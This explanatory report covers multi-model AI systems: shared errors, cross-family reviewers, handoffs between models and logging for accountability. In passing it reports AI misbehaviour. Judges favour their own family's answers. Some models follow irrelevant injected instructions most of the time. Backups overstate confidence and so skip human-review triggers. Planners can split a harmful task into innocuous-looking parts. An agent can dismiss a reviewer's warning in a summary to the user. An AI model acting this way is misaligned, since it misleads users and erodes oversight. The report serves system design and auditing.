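In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. They examined the models' written answers and also their internal activity, using small classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across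 individual pairs, so a team can gain much more by testing particular pairs than by choosing by family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The library could ask both models whether a product can import more than 50,000 records and, separately, whether 50,000 is the most it can import. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses cases in which both models get both questions wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

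Forecasts seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

Different models also tend to find the same bugs when they review code. In *PROBE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the same code nine times. Another model found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those that Luna never found. For most types of bug, Luna's runs overlapped several times as much with each other as with the list of bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Adding a human reviewer may therefore help more than adding a third or fourth model.

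### Two agents against sixteen

In June 2026 *Harvard Business Review* repeated a claim that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones. The claim almost certainly comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The study used three open-weight models, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Groups of agents answered questions from seven benchmarks by voting or after a debate. The table gives the results for voting.

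| What differed between the agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% |
| Persona, such as "careful logician" | 8 | 65.4% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 67.7% |

The two agents thus differed in both model and persona. With different models alone, it took four.

Sixteen identical agents are also an easy baseline to beat, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly improves beyond about four identical agents. The other twelve mostly add cost. The baseline is also averaged over the three models, including the weakest, so a mixed group could beat it partly by containing a better model. A team choosing a system would want to know whether the mixed group beats several copies of the best model.

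Chen cites earlier work in which repeated answers from the best model often beat answers from a mix of models, because mixing helped only when the models were about equally good. In Chen's own tests, a diverse group beat repeated answers from one model when quality was matched. These results are compatible if a second family helps when it is nearly as capable as the first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may not apply to larger models or to agents that use tools.

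### Judges that favor their own family

A reviewer can also be biased toward writing from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models choose the better of two answers in 9,312 comparisons. Models could judge answers from their own family, but not answers they had written themselves. The study compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges, so that a family with better answers wouldn't make its judge look biased. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

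Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own family. Each token was about twice as predictable to the judge when the answer came from its own family, and the preference shrank by 61% when the analysis accounted for this. The order of the answers mattered more than family. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner when the two answers were swapped, so a team that compares drafts this way should present them in both orders.

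The bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favored their own answers, while the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, was close to neutral. It also cites a study in which Haiku strongly favored its own answers on programming but favored other models' answers on medicine. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses leading models as judges, found that the judges had no strong preference for their own families.

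Shared errors can produce a similar effect even when the judge has no preference for familiar writing. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

Using another family reduces some of these problems, but no family is the best reviewer for everything. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models on questions that contained misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, adding a second Qwen model as auditor raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, but the best family depended on the cue.

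### Products with a second family as reviewer

In April 2026, GitHub introduced a reviewer called Rubber Duck for Copilot CLI, its command-line programming agent. When Claude did the main work, GPT-5.4 reviewed its plans, code and tests. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. Since May, a Claude reviewer has also been available for sessions that run on GPT (GitHub, 2026), and GPT-5.5 can review Claude's work.

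On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take over 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. But GitHub reports no comparison with a Claude reviewer, so the gain may come from having any reviewer, or from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model than Sonnet.

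Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in Researcher, its report-writing agent. GPT writes the draft, and Claude then checks its structure, completeness and citations, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft's claim that this raised Researcher's score on a research benchmark by 13.8%. Working out how much of that gain came from using a different family would also require the score when GPT reviews its own draft.

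*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a code review in which a GPT-based agent and Claude Opus each found problems that the other missed. The same model can also find different problems on a second run, so without repeat runs nobody can tell how many of the differences were due to family. Some may also have come from the setup, since the two agents had different token budgets and only one could run the code.

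*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most discouraging evidence. Ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones, written by the same ten models. They judged 53% correctly, hardly better than chance. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

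A team that replaces a Claude reviewer with a GPT one will therefore catch more bad code, mostly because GPT rejects more code overall, correct code included. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, no model's rejection rate for wrong code exceeded its rate for correct code by more than 15 percentage points. Suppose 80 of 100 code changes are correct and a strict reviewer rejects 40 of those 80. It would then reject at most 13 of the 20 wrong ones (65%), so at least 75% of its rejections would be mistaken. The reviewers in these tests only accepted or rejected finished code. Rubber Duck also reviews plans and suggests specific corrections, which may well be more useful.

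An outside test helped more reliably. The same ten agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last. They completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when they were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it. For two of the models, one round of feedback naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds saying only that the work was wrong.

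For the library, the best use of a second family is probably to check particular claims against the original pages. If Gemini read the same notes as Claude, neither model would see facts that the notes omit. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a check based on independent sources approved 22.9%.

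### Moving prompts between models

Different training also makes models respond differently to the same instructions, which is why Cursor dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from its SQLite experiment. Lin reports that Sol seemed more sensitive than the other models to literal and emphasized wording, and fell into "runaway spirals" that none of the others produced. Cursor had no time to adjust its prompts to such a new model, and adjusting them only for Sol would have made the comparison unfair.

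Suppose a developer whose model tends to stop too early writes "ALWAYS check for further problems before finishing". One model might simply check more thoroughly, while another follows the instruction literally, finds a further problem after every check and never finishes. Limits on steps and spending would stop the run, but someone would still have to rewrite the instruction.

Tool calls cause fewer problems because a gateway can convert one vendor's format to another's, though it can't change a model's habits, such as whether it calls several tools at once or leaves optional fields empty. Hidden reasoning is harder to transfer because vendors often withhold the full reasoning or return it in an encrypted form that only their own models can use. A new model then receives a record of what the old one did without all of the reasoning behind it.

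Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how changing models partway through a conversation affects performance. One model handled every turn but the last, and another gave the final answer. They tested all pairs of nine models from several vendors on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each pair's score with the score the final model got when it handled the whole conversation.

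On a benchmark of accumulating instructions, such as format and length, switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change, compared with about four expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when it took over from GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano did best when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the score covered the whole conversation and Sonnet had followed the earlier instructions better.

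The other benchmark consisted of questions about a passage, and switching models changed scores by at most about four points. The passage stayed in the context throughout, so the final model could have corrected earlier mistakes. Khraishi and colleagues think it sometimes kept to the previous model's answers instead. Switches among GPT-5 models made almost no difference on this benchmark, but some made a large difference on the first.

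### Taking over a half-finished task

An agent's record is much longer than these conversations, and a model that takes over may have to continue from bad decisions. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in 58,000 bug-fixing runs. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The results below cover tasks that the small model had not finished before the switch.

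| Arrangement | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model takes over with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model takes over with only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong model discards everything and starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
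| Strong model from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Giving Opus Haiku's full record was the worst way to rescue a task. It solved fewer problems than starting again with Opus and cost more, even counting Haiku's wasted work. Ganz and colleagues assumed that a fresh start would succeed as often as using Opus throughout.

The record helped when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku, taking over from Opus, solved 65.6% of tasks with the full record and 60.9% with only the edited files. Luna, taking over from Sol, solved 81.0% and 75.4%. The weaker models evidently had a good record to guide them, whereas a bad record misled the stronger models in the opposite switch.

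Both pairs stayed within one family, so the experiment doesn't measure the added difficulty of changing vendors. It does suggest that when a strong model becomes unavailable, failover software should probably pass the record to the backup. If a weak model is stuck, the stronger one should probably start from scratch, unless the weak model has already sent emails or taken other actions that a restart would repeat. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies the related case of an agent whose model changes between sessions.

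### Why testing grows so quickly

Hua and colleagues tested all 81 combinations of nine candidate models in two roles (9 × 9). A third role would raise the total to 729. Testing each role separately isn't a substitute, because a planner's value depends on what the next model does with its plan.

When one of the nine models is updated, every combination that contains it needs another test. That means retesting 17 of the 81 combinations with two roles, or 217 of the 729 with three. At the 64 cents per combination that Hua and colleagues spent on one benchmark, the three-role tests would cost about $139 per update, and more if the third role made each run longer. Their search method can reduce the number of runs, but someone still has to keep the test questions current and examine the failures.

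Testing many combinations can also make the winner look better than it is. With 200 questions, a score of about 75% has a standard error of roughly three points. The highest of 81 scores is probably due partly to luck, so a team should test the winner again on new questions.

Most teams can use far fewer combinations. If an agent has three roles, each with one main model and one backup, the team can test all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through a possible backup before deploying it. They also found that two numbers per model, one for its effect on later models and one for its sensitivity to earlier ones, explained about 70% of the variation between pairs. A team could use such estimates to decide which pairs to test first.

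### When a backup behaves differently

A backup model can keep an agent running but change how it treats people. Suppose a library uses an agent to answer email, and someone claiming to be a reader's husband asks what the reader has borrowed. One model might refuse, another might ask for proof, and a third might look up the record. All three could score equally well on ordinary questions about opening hours.

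The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment show how large such differences can be. If a team's Claude reviewer became unavailable and a GPT model took over, the new reviewer could send about half of the correct code back for repair. If Claude replaced GPT instead, it would let most of the wrong code through. An availability monitor would record a successful switch in both cases.

Models also differ in how they handle conflicting instructions. Based on tests by Mavali and colleagues, an agent that switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 would follow irrelevant instructions 73% of the time instead of 6%. Differences in how models express uncertainty cause a subtler problem. If the software requests human help whenever the model reports less than 80% confidence, it will almost never do so with a backup model that reports 90% for nearly everything.

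A system's average safety rate can hide a weak backup model. Suppose the main model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the backup with 10%, and the backup handles 5% of the traffic. The overall rate is 1.45%, close to the main model's, but the backup produces about a third of the harmful answers. During an outage, when the backup handles all the traffic, the rate rises to 10%.

Vendors' safety reports mostly describe one model at a time, sometimes together with the vendor's own filters. They don't show what happens when one vendor's model reads a document, another's acts on it and a third's approves the result. A model that receives only part of a task may also be unable to recognize that the whole is harmful. For example, a worker model might refuse to identify library users who are probably ill, but list everyone who borrowed certain medical books if a planner model asks for only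 that.

Measurements of shared errors give some idea of how well one model can protect against another's mistakes. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or new question as a possible warning sign. It also recommends including different methods, such as human review, and recording where each model comes from when assessing the risks of a whole system.

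A team can test how its own combinations of models behave. It could collect 200 cases, including requests the agent should refuse, harmless requests that sound alarming, questions the documents don't answer and conflicting instructions. Testing all eight configurations on these cases takes 1,600 runs. Some runs should start with one model and switch to another partway through. Zero failures in 200 cases would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

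### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the library buys a product that can't import its 80,000 records. Haiku's note left out the import limit, Opus proceeded as if there were none, and Gemini approved the draft after comparing it with the note instead of the page. Each vendor could argue that its model worked as described. The library chose the models and decided what each would read, so it will usually have to answer to the town first. Whether it can recover anything from a vendor depends on the contracts, which often limit liability for wrong answers.

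A customer who buys a finished product containing several models has a clearer legal position, at least on data protection. Microsoft requires a customer's administrator to allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Claude's review in Researcher. It calls Anthropic a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles data on its behalf. Under the GDPR, a supplier remains liable to its customer if its subprocessor fails to protect personal data, but this rule doesn't cover who is liable for a bad recommendation.

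Finding the cause requires a record of every step, because an ordinary log of requests and final answers would show that the recommendation was wrong but not which model made the first mistake.

| Question after a failure | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which model did each step? | The exact version and supplier for every message, including summaries |
| Why did that model do it? | The router's decision or the error that caused a switch |
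| What information did it have? | The full input, instructions and settings |
| What did it do? | Its output, each tool call and the result |
| Did a reviewer object? | The full review and what the agent changed in response |
| Did a filter intervene? | The blocked request and the model that answered instead |

A reviewer's exact words can be lost when another agent summarizes them. In Copilot CLI, the main agent decides what to do with a critique and gives the user a summary of it, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. If the reviewer warned of a serious fault and the main agent dismissed it, the user might not learn this from the summary. The log should therefore store the original critique separately.

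With a complete log, the library can replay the failure and change one thing at a time. It could give Opus a corrected note or have a different model read the page. It should repeat each version several times because answers vary. If Opus rejects the product in nine of ten runs once the note includes the import limit, the original note was probably the main cause. The library should run these tests soon after a failure, because a vendor may retire the model. The logs also contain everything the agent read, including readers' private emails, so they need the same protection as the originals.
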